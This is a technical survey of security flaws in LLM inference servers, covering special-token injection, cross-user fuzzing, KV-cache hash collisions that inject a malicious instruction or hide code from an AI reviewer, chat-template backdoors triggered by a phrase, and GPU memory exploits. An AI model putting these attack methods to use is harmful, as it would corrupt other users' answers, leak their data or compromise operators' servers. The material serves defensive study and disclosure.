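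Karpathy's post recommends turning the option on, having the program insert the genuine tokens itself, and turning off another default that automatically adds a start-of-text token. This solves the problem, but developers have to write and test code for each model's format, while a chat template comes with the model and works immediately. Willison hoped that the library's function for applying chat templates would already keep reserved tokens separate from message text, and asked for confirmation. In later tests by Yang and colleagues, ordinary messages produced reserved tokens, which suggests that it does not.

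Some software accepts special tokens typed as text even more explicitly. The tokenizer code for Qwen-VL, an earlier Qwen model, has a parameter that specifies which special tokens a text may contain, and vLLM's version sets it to "all" by default.

Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* explains that the company's models used to receive the markers around an instruction as ordinary text, which took about three tokens each. Anyone could type the same characters and get the same tokens. Mistral replaced each marker with a single reserved token, partly to make its models more robust against prompt injection. A tokenizer that converts markers in a user's text into the reserved tokens removes that benefit.

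If a server encoded users' text separately, a typed image marker would not count as an image, and vLLM's old code would have had nothing to look up. vLLM could also have prevented the crash by comparing the number of markers with the number of files before numbering the positions. That check would work even if the model's publisher had not labelled the markers as special, a case that the option misses.

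## Fuzzing of requests that share a server

Each crash caused by special tokens came from a single sender. Other failures appear only when several users' requests overlap, because an inference server processes those requests together and lets them share memory.

### What separates one user from another

An inference server handles all its users' requests in the same processes, so the operating system's memory isolation between processes does not protect users from each other. The server batches their prompts together and stores their intermediate results in one pool of KV cache blocks.

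vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how the server manages this pool. Each block has a counter of the requests that are using it. When the counter reaches zero, the block joins a queue of free blocks but keeps its contents, so a later prompt with the same beginning can still reuse them. If the server needs the space first, it assigns the block to another request, which writes its own results over the old ones.

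The server therefore keeps users' data apart largely through bookkeeping. A wrong counter or block number could make it use one person's data in another person's answer. Every read and write would still fall inside the server's reserved memory, so a tool that looks for out-of-bounds writes would miss the error.

### Timed traces and rounding errors

Zhao and colleagues built a greybox fuzzer called GRIEF to test this boundary. It gets some feedback from inside the program, unlike the black-box fuzzer that Ding and Xu used, which found no leaks between users. GRIEF's input is a trace, a timed list of events in which several clients send or cancel requests, whereas most fuzzers vary one input at a time, such as a file. GRIEF varies the timing, prompt lengths and settings, and checks for crashes, hangs, unusual delays and altered answers.

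Altered answers are the hardest to judge, because an answer can change without any fault in the server. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), GPU kernels split long sums differently depending on the batch size. A user's answer can therefore change when other people's requests join the batch.

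Chugh describes an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt on a large Qwen3 model produced 80 different replies, even though the server always chose the most likely token. All the replies began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines, an AI company, as concluding that changes in load are the main reason nearly all services give inconsistent answers.

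To separate faults from rounding, GRIEF replays a suspicious trace under controlled conditions and compares log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to tokens. Suppose, for example, rounding changes the difference between two log-probabilities by at most 0.01.

| | Likeliest token, request running alone | Second likeliest | Difference in log-probability | Could rounding swap them? |
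|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | 40.1% | 40.0% | 0.0025 | Yes |
| Clear choice | 95% | 1% | 4.6 | No |

If a request that runs alongside others produces the token that ranked second when it ran alone, rounding may be the cause, provided the top two tokens had nearly equal scores. If their scores were far apart, something else has changed the calculation. The test has to check the first token that differs, because each later token depends on the ones before it.

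Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM 0.18.0 and 0.19.0 and on SGLang 0.5.10.post1, mostly with a small Qwen model on one NVIDIA H100 GPU. They reported 15 vulnerabilities, but the entries in the paper's table add up to only 13, so the exact total is unclear. Developers confirmed 10 of them, and two received CVEs. The researchers withheld the details needed to reproduce findings that were still under disclosure, so outsiders can examine little beyond three case studies.

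### Wrong answers and CVE-2026-7141

In one case study, a client's requests changed the answers that vLLM gave to other users. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B school-level maths problems with known answers and ran each problem ten times under each of three conditions.

In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. The correct total is 24 + 48 + 15 = 87.

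| Condition | What ran alongside the problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | 87 |
| Benign-concurrent | A normal request | 87 |
| Attack-concurrent | A request designed to trigger the suspected fault | 63 |

In the third condition, the reply left out the friend's 24 outfits and added 48 and 15 to get 63. It was fluent and neatly formatted, so neither the user nor the operator would have noticed a malfunction. The researchers counted an answer as corrupted only if it had been stable when the request ran alone and alongside a benign request, and the final answer then became wrong or lost its expected marker. This problem would not have counted if the run with the benign request had also produced 63.

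Some replies counted as errors contained the correct answer. In a problem about chicken feed, the model worked out the correct answer, 20, but kept rechecking itself until the reply was cut short. The scoring program took the last number it found, 40. In a problem about planting trees, the model began with a wrong answer of 3,200 and then correctly calculated 1,240. A person could probably have recovered the right answer from either reply, but a program that extracts one number could not. The case study doesn't report the share of problems that went wrong.

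The researchers then tested whether the wording of the attacker's prompt mattered. They replayed the affected schedules with three unrelated trigger prompts: the fuzzer's original text, a repeated artificial string and a long series of digits. Each affected request produced the same corrupted output, bit for bit, with all three.

Changing the attacker's text from prose to digits did not change the victim's reply, as it should have if the text had reached the victim's prompt in readable form. The effect was therefore neither prompt injection nor a direct leak of text. The victim's own prompt and its place in the schedule determined the wrong answer, so the attacker could cause an error but could not choose it, for example to recommend a fraudulent website to other users.

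The identical outputs also fit poorly with the first public explanation. Zyz3366 (2026), in *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, reported that vLLM reused cache blocks without clearing them, so one user's conversation could influence another's reply or appear in it word for word. Three unrelated prompts would have left different numbers in those blocks. If the victim's calculation had used them, the replies probably would not have been identical.

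*Zero recycled KV cache blocks for FullAttention models* (AjAnubolu, 2026) proposed a fix based on this explanation. It would clear reused blocks for ordinary models, as vLLM already did for some models with a different internal structure. Old numbers in the unused part of a block normally have no effect, because the calculation multiplies them by zero. But some failed calculations leave a special value called "not a number", and zero times that value is still "not a number", so the error can spread. The proposal was still open in May 2026.

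According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), the proposed patch did not fix the problem, and the vulnerability's existence is disputed. The record, last updated in August, quotes a third party who attributes the different answers to batching and rounding, which is expected behaviour in vLLM. The flaw has a severity score of 5.6. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) listed no evidence of real attacks as of October 30.

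The experiment doesn't settle this dispute. The answers stayed stable when a normal request shared the batch, which is evidence against rounding because that request also changed the batch. But rounding depends on the exact size and composition of the batch, and the trigger request may have produced a combination that the normal one did not. Rounding would also explain why the attacker's words made no difference, if the three prompts led to batches of the same shape.

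vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes an optional setting that makes a reply independent of the size and order of its batch. Repeating the requests with this setting on would directly test whether rounding caused the wrong answers. The setting is still in beta, but its developers have checked it on Qwen3-8B, the model in the case study. If the wrong answers persisted, rounding would be very unlikely to be the cause. If they disappeared, rounding would be the more likely explanation, but not a certain one, because the setting also turns off some optimisations that might contain a real fault.

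Leftover memory has caused a better-documented flaw elsewhere in vLLM. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-53923* describes GPU code for GGUF model files that reserved a large array without clearing it. Because of an integer error, the code then filled only part of the array, and the rest could contain data from other users' requests. The bug was in how vLLM handled the model's own arrays, so it isn't evidence that one user's prompt can corrupt another's answer.

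### Eight clients starved by one

The second case study, on speed, has a much clearer result. Eight clients sent ordinary requests to a server. One attacker then sent the same valid request repeatedly, waiting for each to finish before sending the next.

| | Before the attack | During the attack (47 minutes) | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' requests served | 3,618 | 16 | 3,552 |
| Median wait for the first token | 12.1 milliseconds | 18.8 seconds | 12.2 milliseconds |
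| Wait that 99% of requests did not exceed | 26.8 milliseconds | 30.7 seconds | 23.4 milliseconds |

The median wait rose about 1,550-fold, counting only the 16 requests that received any reply. After that, the victims received no further replies until the attack ended. The server did not crash or report an error, and it kept processing the attacker's requests.

The cause was in vLLM's engine core, where a single loop prepares every step for the GPU. The attacker's request greatly increased the loop's work on the CPU. The researchers traced the operating system's activity and found that the operating system repeatedly suspended the loop, which left the GPU idle between steps.

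In an ordinary queue, a long request keeps the GPU busy while others wait, and the engine can shorten the queue by giving each request a turn. Here the loop that schedules the turns was itself suspended, so a fairer order would not have helped. A limit on requests that create this much work, applied before they reach the engine, should help more.

The tested model had only half a billion parameters, so each GPU step was very short. The researchers regard this as a strength, because using a small model on a fast GPU shows that the server was not simply overloaded. But the small model may also exaggerate the slowdown. Each GPU step takes longer in a larger model, so the same extra processor work would probably slow the server by a smaller factor.

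### A crash from individually valid requests

GRIEF found the third fault, a crash in SGLang, in about two minutes and fewer than 200 attempts. The researchers replayed the 53-event trace on a newly started server, which crashed after about ten seconds.

The server hosted a base model and two LoRA adapters. The trace combined four conditions: a nearly full KV cache, prompts of very different lengths, simultaneous requests for the base model and both adapters, and a burst of requests for one adapter. SGLang handled each condition without trouble when it occurred alone.

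Together, they caused a brief mismatch between the SGLang scheduler's list of adapters in use and another component's record of the adapters actually loaded. During the mismatch, the scheduler sent through a batch that exceeded the adapter limit. An assertion detected the contradiction and stopped the process.

Operators would have difficulty finding the cause, because the server crashes slightly later than the requests that trigger the fault. Its log shows mostly normal work and successful replies until the assertion fails. A test that sends one request at a time would never find the fault.

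In all three case studies, the attacker needed some control over timing, and in at least some of them also over the choice of adapter or other settings. Someone who writes a web page mostly lacks this control. The meaning of the text didn't matter, so these attacks come from an API client's traffic rather than from a malicious prompt in the usual sense.

### Cache entries with predictable names

Text matters more in an attack on the prefix cache, the part of the KV cache that requests share. vLLM recognises a repeated block by a hash of the previous block's hash, the tokens in the block, and extra information such as which images it contains. If two different blocks have the same hash (a collision), the server treats them as identical and reuses the wrong results.

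vLLM originally used Python's built-in hash function. According to CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), a copy of the advisory for CVE-2025-25183, Python 3.12 changed the hash of the empty value `None` to a fixed number. vLLM's hashes had relied on this value to differ each time the server started. With a fixed value, anyone could calculate them in advance on their own computer.

An accidental collision was still extremely unlikely. The advisory assumes a cache of 50,000 prompts with 300 tokens each, which comes to about 940,000 blocks of 16 tokens. A new prompt of the same length has about 19 blocks, so the server makes roughly 18 million comparisons. Python's hashes have 64 bits, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. The chance of a collision is therefore

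(1.8 × 10⁷) / (1.8 × 10¹⁹) = 10⁻¹²,

or once every trillion requests.

An attacker can also create a hash collision deliberately, as Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cache Me, Catch You*. Because the steps of Python's hash function can be reversed, they could calculate forwards from the start of a block and backwards from the desired hash, and look for two results that matched. In principle, this reduces the search from about 2⁶⁴ attempts to two lists of about 2³² entries each. Finding a collision took around 30 minutes on two processor cores and cost about $0.05.

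The researchers tested the attack on vLLM 0.6.4, using a Qwen model with the published system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. One block of the prompt contained the current date. The researchers wrote a replacement block with 12 tokens of malicious instruction, which gave a false name for a common Python package, and four meaningless tokens that made the block's hash match the original's. When a later request contained the genuine date, the server used the stored results for the malicious instruction.

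A popular system prompt is normally already in the cache, so an attacker can't add a false entry before the genuine one. Including the date in the prompt gave the attacker an opening, because each new date creates a new block at midnight. An attacker who sent the false block a few minutes before midnight could affect everyone sharing the cache for the next 24 hours.

Unlike in CVE-2026-7141, the attacker here chooses what other users' requests contain. The attack combines server exploitation with prompt injection. The server uses the wrong data, and the model then follows an instruction that isn't in the victim's prompt. A filter that checks that prompt would find only the date.

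An attacker who only supplies a document could also use collisions. Wu and colleagues built a program that asked a model to review code for malicious packages. They added four tokens to the malicious part so that its block had the same hash as a harmless block earlier in the prompt. The server reused the harmless block's results, so the model never processed the malicious lines and the review found no problem. The attacker only needed to know the system prompt and submit the code. Plain text of ordinary length thus made the inference server itself work incorrectly, though it gave the attacker no control over the machine.

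CVE-2025-25183 is nevertheless rated only "low" severity. That seems reasonable for the server, which keeps running and reveals nothing, but it understates the risk to an application that relies on the model to approve code.

vLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.7.2 by starting the calculation from a random value. Wu and colleagues estimate that an attacker would then need about a trillion requests, at a cost of $88 million. vLLM later added SHA-256, a hash function designed to resist deliberate collisions, and made it the default in version 0.11. An older edition of vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* puts the extra time at about 6 milliseconds for 50,000 tokens. Operators can still choose a faster hash function without this protection, and the current documentation warns them of the risk on shared servers.

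Wu and colleagues also list AIBrix, LMDeploy, rtp-llm and Text Generation Inference as vulnerable to prefix collisions. SGLang was not vulnerable, because it compares the tokens themselves instead of hashes.

### Reuse that depends on a false assumption

*HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that a better hash function cannot prevent. It targets a newer type of cache. Ordinary prefix caching reuses a block only if everything before it is the same. Some newer systems, such as LMCache, also reuse results for a passage that appears elsewhere in a prompt, after different text. This saves more work, for example when many employees ask questions about the same company handbook.

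The stored results for a passage also depend on the text before it. An attacker can send a prompt that contains carefully optimised text followed by the handbook, and the server then stores results for the handbook that are affected by the attacker's text. When a colleague asks about the handbook, the server finds the same words and reuses those results. The attack requires no hash collision and nothing malicious in the colleague's prompt.

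Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 94% on a single attempt. The attack still worked when the server recalculated half of the reused tokens, more than the 10% to 20% that such systems normally recalculate to keep answers accurate. Text optimised on one model could also affect others.

The attack requires users to share a cache that ignores position, so it doesn't apply to vLLM's standard prefix caching. Where it does apply, it is more useful to an attacker than the one in GRIEF's first case study, because the attacker decides how the victim's answer changes. The vulnerability is also harder to fix than a faulty counter, because the server is working as designed.

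### "Buffer overflow" in mixture-of-experts models

*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) had already shown that users in the same batch could affect each other through the model's design. It examines mixture-of-experts models, whose sub-networks are called experts. Some implementations limit the number of tokens each expert can process per batch.

Suppose an expert can take four tokens, and the model sends it four from an attacker's request. If the model also sends it a victim's token, there is no room, and the model may have to process that token without the expert. This can make the victim's answer worse or change it in a way the attacker planned.

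The limit works and the model leaves out the excess tokens, so the attack does not corrupt memory, despite the paper's title. It can change an answer, but it gives the attacker no way to run code.

Interactions between requests on a shared server can also reveal data. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes an attack on models in which each expert chooses its tokens. An attacker whose request shares a batch with the victim's can check a guess at the whole prompt with two queries. Recovering an unknown prompt takes on the order of *VM*² queries, where *V* is the vocabulary size and *M* is the prompt's length. For a vocabulary of 32,000 and a prompt of ten tokens, that is roughly 3.2 million queries, all of which must share a batch with the victim's prompt. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes a simpler attack that infers other users' prompts by timing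 replies from shared caches.

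## Experiments on memory corruption in the GPU

The attacks on shared servers changed answers, revealed data or slowed other users down, but none gave the attacker control over memory. A memory error in the GPU, where the server does most of its computation, might give that control. Researchers have studied such errors since at least 2016, mostly with small test programs and image models.

### How GPU memory differs

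A GPU runs a kernel in thousands of threads at once, and each thread uses its own number to find the data it should process. Suppose a kernel handles one token per thread and the program launches threads in groups of 256. A prompt of 800 tokens needs four groups, or 1,024 threads, so 224 threads have no token. Unless the programmer adds a check that stops these threads, they read or write past the end of the array. According to *CuFuzz* (2026), CUDA inherits this weakness from C and C++.

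Global memory holds data for the whole program, including the model's weights and the KV cache. Local memory belongs to a single thread, and shared memory to one group of threads. In *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) found that each item in local memory has a second address that any thread in the program can use. An out-of-bounds write to global memory can therefore also change another thread's private data.

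The GPU reports an error when a kernel uses an address outside the program's memory, but it doesn't check whether the address belongs to the right array. vLLM reserves most of the GPU's memory when it starts, so a stray write may well land on a valid address. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) describes a test of an out-of-bounds read, in which 64 threads read a shared-memory array of 48 elements. The last 16 threads received zeros, and none of the three generations of NVIDIA GPU tested reported an error.

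Operating systems stop ordinary processors from executing data, but Guo and colleagues found no such protection on five NVIDIA GPUs released since 2017. A faulty write could also replace a GPU kernel's instructions. The hardware can make memory read-only, which worked when the researchers turned it on, but NVIDIA's driver left this setting off even for code.

Device-side assertions, the checks that programmers write into GPU kernels, turn possible memory corruption into denial of service, because the process normally has to restart after one fails. They cover only the accesses that the programmer thought to check, and each one adds work to code tuned for speed.

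### Attacks that began with a flawed kernel

According to Guo and colleagues, the "mind control attack" was the first attack on deep-learning software through GPU memory. Park and colleagues published it in 2021 after experiments on two older NVIDIA graphics cards. As *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the attacker exploits a memory error in a kernel to run code on the GPU, then overwrites some of the model's kernels so that they do nothing. The model still returns predictions, but they are no better than random guesses. When Almusaddar and colleagues carried out the attack on a newer GPU, a Tesla V100, it stopped the second of a small image model's eight kernels from running.

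Guo and colleagues tested an attack by a remote user who could only send requests to an image-recognition service but knew where the model's weights were in memory. The attack relied on a flaw that the researchers had planted, because they had found no suitable one in real deep-learning frameworks and left that search to others.

The researchers' kernel copied part of the user's image into a local array with room for 64 numbers, without checking whether it would fit. The size of the image determined how much the kernel copied, so data from an oversized image ran past the end of the array and replaced a return address, which determines where the program continues after a function ends. In one version of the attack, the image data contained GPU instructions and the new address pointed to them. These instructions overwrote weights in the model's first layer with large numbers. The service kept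 the weights in memory between requests, so every later user received answers from the damaged model.

Changing 10% of the first layer's weights lowered the accuracy of one model, a vision transformer, from 93.64% to 0.09%. In the other version, the attacker chained together short pieces of code already on the GPU, a method called return-oriented programming, instead of injecting code. The attacker could choose which weights to overwrite but not the new values, which happened to be small. Overwriting the whole first layer this way lowered the same model's accuracy only to 88.54%.

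The researchers also attacked three small language models from Google's Flan-T5 family, again assuming a flaw in the code that prepares the input. Injected code reduced all three to random guessing. Return-oriented programming lowered the largest model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 42.0% to 35.0%, where guessing would give about 25%.

Two conditions made the planted flaw easier to exploit than a typical one. The service ran on a virtual GPU, where NVIDIA's address randomisation had no effect, and the vulnerable function kept its return address in memory. Compilers often keep the return address in a register instead, where an overflow can't reach it, and Guo and colleagues found that NVIDIA's optimised libraries almost always keep it there. An overflow in one of those libraries might still damage data, but it would be harder to use to run an attacker's code.

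### From the GPU to the host

These attacks controlled the GPU but not the host, the computer that sends it work. *CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) describes an attack that also stays on the GPU but gains more control there. Guo and colleagues had counted 52 reusable pieces of code in a library that every CUDA program loads, too few for arbitrary computation. Roels and colleagues found 278 and showed that an attacker could combine them to carry out any computation. The victim they assumed resembles an inference server, in which a CPU program receives input, runs a kernel on it and returns the result. The attack does not require an error in the CPU program but, like the earlier ones, it assumes a flaw in the kernel.

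The researchers also tested the stack canary, a defence in NVIDIA's compiler that places a secret number in front of the return address. An overflow that reaches the address also changes the secret, and a check then stops the kernel. The secret has seven random bytes and stays the same until the CPU program restarts, so an attacker who can overwrite one byte at a time can guess each byte separately, in at most 7 × 256 = 1,792 attempts.

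This works only if the CPU program survives every wrong guess and keeps launching kernels. Roels and colleagues report that it does. On a server that restarts its GPU worker after each GPU error, the secret would change every time, so earlier guesses would not help with later ones. The attacker would cause a long series of crashes, which an operator should notice.

*GHost in the Shell* (Roh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extended these attacks from the GPU to the host by using a Linux feature called heterogeneous memory management. This feature lets a GPU kernel read and write the CPU program's memory directly, so developers don't have to copy data back and forth. NVIDIA's open-source driver has enabled it by default since version 535 on recent versions of Linux, and it can expose programs that were not written to use it.

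Code running on the GPU could work out where the CPU program kept its data, because NVIDIA's software stored that information where it could be found starting from a fixed address. The code could then overwrite a return address in the CPU program while that program waited for the GPU to finish. Roh and colleagues confirmed that they could redirect a PyTorch process to an address of their choice. An attacker with this control could read other users' inputs, including data that never reached the GPU.

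Roh and colleagues assumed that PyTorch contained a vulnerable kernel and that a client could trigger it with crafted input. Their result means that, on an affected system, a memory error in a kernel could lead to remote code execution on the server. They also built a defence that restricts kernels to data the CPU program deliberately shares with them, but it requires a modified driver and recompiled programs.

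### Which parts of a prompt reach a kernel

A text prompt could start such an attack only if a value derived from the text made a kernel write to the wrong memory location. In vLLM, the engine core passes work to the GPU workers through shared memory, as Radway and colleagues describe. The kernels these workers launch receive several numbers that depend on the prompt.

| Value | User's influence | What a kernel does with it | What stands in the way |
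|---|---|---|---|
| Token number | Chooses the text | Reads that row of the embedding table | The tokenizer's fixed vocabulary; assertions on the GPU |
| Prompt length | Chooses the amount of text | Processes that many tokens | The server's length limit |
| Position | Follows from length and media | Reads the entry for that position in a table | The length limit; integers large enough for the index |
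| Cache block number | Indirect, through length, timing and repeated text | Writes new results to that block, or reads old ones | The scheduler, which assigns the blocks |
| Sampled token number | Influences the scores and chooses settings | Uses it as input for the next step | The sampling kernel, which should return only valid numbers |

The cache block number deserves the most attention, because kernels use it to decide where to write. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes how vLLM arranges the cache on the GPU. Every token has two sets of stored results, called keys and values. They are in one continuous array, with all the blocks of keys first and all the blocks of values after them. If a layer of the model stores eight groups of 128 keys per token, at two bytes each, a block of 16 tokens takes up

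16 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 bytes.

A block number that is one too high moves the write 32,768 bytes further, into a block that may belong to another user. If there are *N* blocks, numbered from 0, a key meant for the nonexistent block *N* lands in the first block of values. Both writes stay inside the array, so the GPU reports no error. By convention, vLLM doesn't overwrite finished blocks, but their memory remains writable. *KVGuard* (2026) presents a safety checker for such caches.

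However, a user can't put a block number into a prompt, and repeated text can only make the scheduler reuse existing blocks. An attacker would need a separate bug in how the scheduler tracks blocks.

A flaw in vLLM's speculative decoding (CVE-2026-54234) produced an invalid token ID, −1. If each row of the embedding table holds 4,096 two-byte numbers, row −1 would begin 8,192 bytes before the table. A GPU check stopped the worker. Without that check, the lookup would have read the wrong memory but not changed it.

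*An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (2026) cites a related bug report from 2024. A sampling function in FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels for language models, occasionally returned invalid token numbers. The server feeds each sampled token back into the model, so an invalid number could cause the same type of faulty lookup. There is no sign that a user could trigger this on demand.

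Text is most likely to cause a memory error in a GPU kernel through its length. For example, vLLM 0.29.0 fixed an integer overflow that occurred with long inputs in the kernels for LoRA adapters. Ordinary text could presumably have triggered it on a server that used adapters and accepted prompts that long. An attacker would have had little control over the effect, because the faulty index depended mainly on the length of the input.

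A text prompt would also give the attacker little control over what a kernel writes. The image attack worked because the planted kernel copied data that the user had chosen. A GPU instruction is 16 bytes long, the size of four 32-bit token numbers. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens needs only 17 of those 32 bits, so the other 15 are always zero and most instructions can't be written as a series of token numbers. Later kernels write computed results, and only prompt embeddings would let a client directly choose the numbers that the computation starts from.

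No text prompt led to code execution on the GPU in these studies or in the disclosed flaws covered in earlier sections. The three attacks by Guo, Roels, Roh and their colleagues all depended on a kernel flaw that the researchers had planted or assumed. The token injection against TensorRT-LLM's GPU worker went no further than a crash at a failed check.

### How well researchers can test kernels

The lack of a known attack is less reassuring because kernels are hard to test. *IvySyn* (2022) found 33 crashes in PyTorch from invalid memory accesses. The researchers used a memory checker to find the causes of 29, but the other four occurred in GPU kernels, which the checker couldn't analyse.

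NVIDIA's own checker, Compute Sanitizer, does work on GPUs. It inspects every instruction as the program runs, which slows the program considerably, and it can miss errors such as the silent reads of zeros described above. Other tools put a known value on each side of an array and check later whether it has changed. They are fast but can't detect a faulty read or a write that jumps over the known value.

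Newer memory-safety tools have less overhead. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average slowdown of 13% and 0.3% more memory use across 44 programs, including two of Meta's LLaMA language models. According to Lu and colleagues, earlier tools either needed special hardware or software or were too slow for everyday use. A 13% slowdown is acceptable in testing, and some operators might accept it on a server that handles untrusted requests. *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (2026) provides a common set of test programs for comparing such tools.

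AI-written kernels may add to the problem. *KernelArmor* (2026) tried to prove the memory and thread safety of 740 pieces of GPU software. It succeeded for 84, reported possible faults in 582 and reached no conclusion on 74. All but 92 of the 740 were generated kernels from a benchmark, so at least 490 of the 582 with possible faults were generated. The results therefore reveal little about the kernels in today's inference servers, but they give developers a reason to check any generated kernel before adding it to a server.

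## What surveys of reported vulnerabilities show

Public databases record many vulnerabilities in the software around language models, and a prompt can trigger only some of them. Several research teams have collected and sorted these records by cause. Their counts give a rough idea of how prompts compare with other ways of attacking an inference server.

### Sixty vulnerabilities, sorted by attacker

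Sen, Longoria and Liu (2026) presented the most relevant survey in August at WOOT, a workshop on attack techniques. They searched the NVD for llama.cpp, vLLM, Ollama and LocalAI, a program that offers several inference engines through one interface. After checking each record against advisories and code, they kept 60 vulnerabilities: 25 in vLLM, 15 each in llama.cpp and Ollama, and five in LocalAI.

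By cause, 25 of the vulnerabilities involve malicious model files, 17 involve poor checking of API input, seven involve unsafe deserialization, five involve exposed network services, four involve shared caches and two involve web interfaces. Deserialization turns bytes from a file or network connection back into a program's data. It is unsafe if those bytes can make the program run code.

These categories don't show who could carry out each attack. "API input", for example, covers both a malformed schema in a chat request and a command in a LocalAI configuration, which an ordinary chat user can't change. The paper's subcategories are detailed enough to re-sort the flaws by attacker:

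| Who could trigger the flaw | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a model file | 24 | False sizes in the file; code in a chat template |
| Supplier of a model file or, in principle, sender of a huge text | 1 | The llama.cpp tokenizer overflow |
| Someone who can reach an internal port | 11 | Messages that run code when the server unpacks them |
| Client who sends the model a request | 11 | Invalid schemas; text that stalls a parser |
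| Client who shares a cache with other users | 4 | Hash collisions; timing of replies |
| Client who can manage models or settings | 6 | Commands in a configuration; errors that reveal which files exist |
| Author of a web page or script that runs in someone's browser | 3 | Forged requests to a server on the same computer |

An ordinary request could therefore trigger at least 11 of the 60 vulnerabilities, or 18%. Including five borderline cases raises the total to 16, or 27%. Four of these are the cache flaws, which affect other users' answers or privacy while the server keeps running. The fifth is the tokenizer overflow, which needs about 2 GB of text.

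All 11 clear cases are denial-of-service flaws in vLLM. Most depend on something other than the wording of the prompt, such as a schema, a request for 500 alternative answers or a 500 MB HTTP header. Three seem to require only text, and two of those are slow regular expressions in tool-call parsers, which an attacker reaches through the model's output.

The other is in a tokenizer for models that accept media, where the program built up a list inefficiently. If a program copies the whole list each time it adds an item, a list of *n* items takes

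1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2

copies. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 items and 50 million for 10,000, so a prompt ten times as long takes about 100 times as much work.

Counting the tokenizer overflow and two of the cache flaws could bring the number of text-only attacks to six, or 10% of the vulnerabilities surveyed. None of the six offers a realistic way to run code on the server.

However, the survey appears to leave out the most serious flaws that a request could trigger. Sen and colleagues attribute code execution in vLLM to nine vulnerabilities, seven in internal communication and two in the loading of model weights. The embedding flaw, the video flaw and the `eval` call in the Qwen3-Coder parser fit neither group. llama.cpp's `n_discard` flaw is also missing from the API input category, which has no llama.cpp entries. These four flaws may have been disclosed too late for the survey,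 since they all became public after the tokenizer overflow, which it includes.

With these four added, a request could trigger 15 to 20 of 64 vulnerabilities, or 23% to 31%. The share rises only slightly, but the possible damage increases from a crash to control of the machine. The count omits many new flaws that researchers have found in model loading and internal ports, so it isn't an updated estimate.

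The tokenizer overflow shows how much survey results depend on how flaws are classified. Sen and colleagues treat it as a model-file flaw and compare it with errors in reading sizes from GGUF files, whereas the advisory describes text input as the trigger. Both views have some merit, because the researcher who reported the overflow had to change the model file before a text could reach the faulty code.

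### Malicious model files and chat templates

Sen and colleagues found a flaw in how Ollama 0.17.0 read the text lengths stored in a GGUF file. Ollama converted them from unsigned to signed 64-bit integers, so any length of 2⁶³ or more became negative and passed the size check. llama.cpp's tokenizer had a similar flaw.

The bug caused a crash instead of an overflow because Ollama's file parser is written in Go, which stops the program if a position is negative. A 48-byte file was enough to crash the server before anyone typed a prompt.

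Fixing one program doesn't protect others that read the same format. In 2024, llama.cpp had a heap overflow in the code that handles the number of metadata entries in a file (CVE-2024-23605). The developers fixed it, and a recent version handled researchers' test file safely. LocalAI read the file with a different parser, which tried to reserve memory for more than four billion entries until the operating system ended the process.

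Chat templates offer another way to attack through a model file. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates of ordinary models. If the user's latest message contained a particular phrase, the altered template put a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise, it produced the normal prompt.

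The tests covered 18 models in four inference engines. When a prompt contained the trigger phrase, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable change on other prompts. With a different hidden instruction, the models included the attacker's web address in their replies more than 80% of the time. The modified files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face's hub.

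This attack is prompt injection by whoever supplied the file. It changes what the model writes but doesn't exploit the server, which runs the template as designed. The template flaw in llama-cpp-python (CVE-2024-34359) was more serious because it allowed code execution. Running templates in a sandbox prevents the code execution but not the hidden instruction, because the sandbox must allow the conditions and text that templates normally use.

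Many people could receive such a file without noticing. According to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026. Volunteers make many of them by compressing a company's original model, so people who run these models often get the template from a stranger.

A request can also trigger an attack that someone prepared earlier. Sen and colleagues found that LocalAI 3.12.1 let a client import a model configuration containing operating-system commands, then ran those commands when a client later sent a chat request to that model. The wording of the request made no difference, but the attacker needed permission to import configurations.

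### Exposed internal ports

All seven cases of unsafe deserialization are in vLLM and are among the 11 flaws in internal ports. vLLM's processes exchanged data in pickle, a format that can carry instructions as well as data, so anyone who could connect to the ports they used could run code on the server.

In a recent example, the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192 on October 7, a flaw in LMCache, which stores and shares KV cache data for servers such as vLLM. According to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026), the flaw affects LMCache's multiprocess mode, in which the cache runs as a separate server. The workers that run the model send messages to this server through ZeroMQ without logging in.

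LMCache unpacked part of each message with pickle before checking the message's type, so any code the sender had included ran before LMCache could reject the message. In the project's official container images, that code ran as root, with full control within the container.

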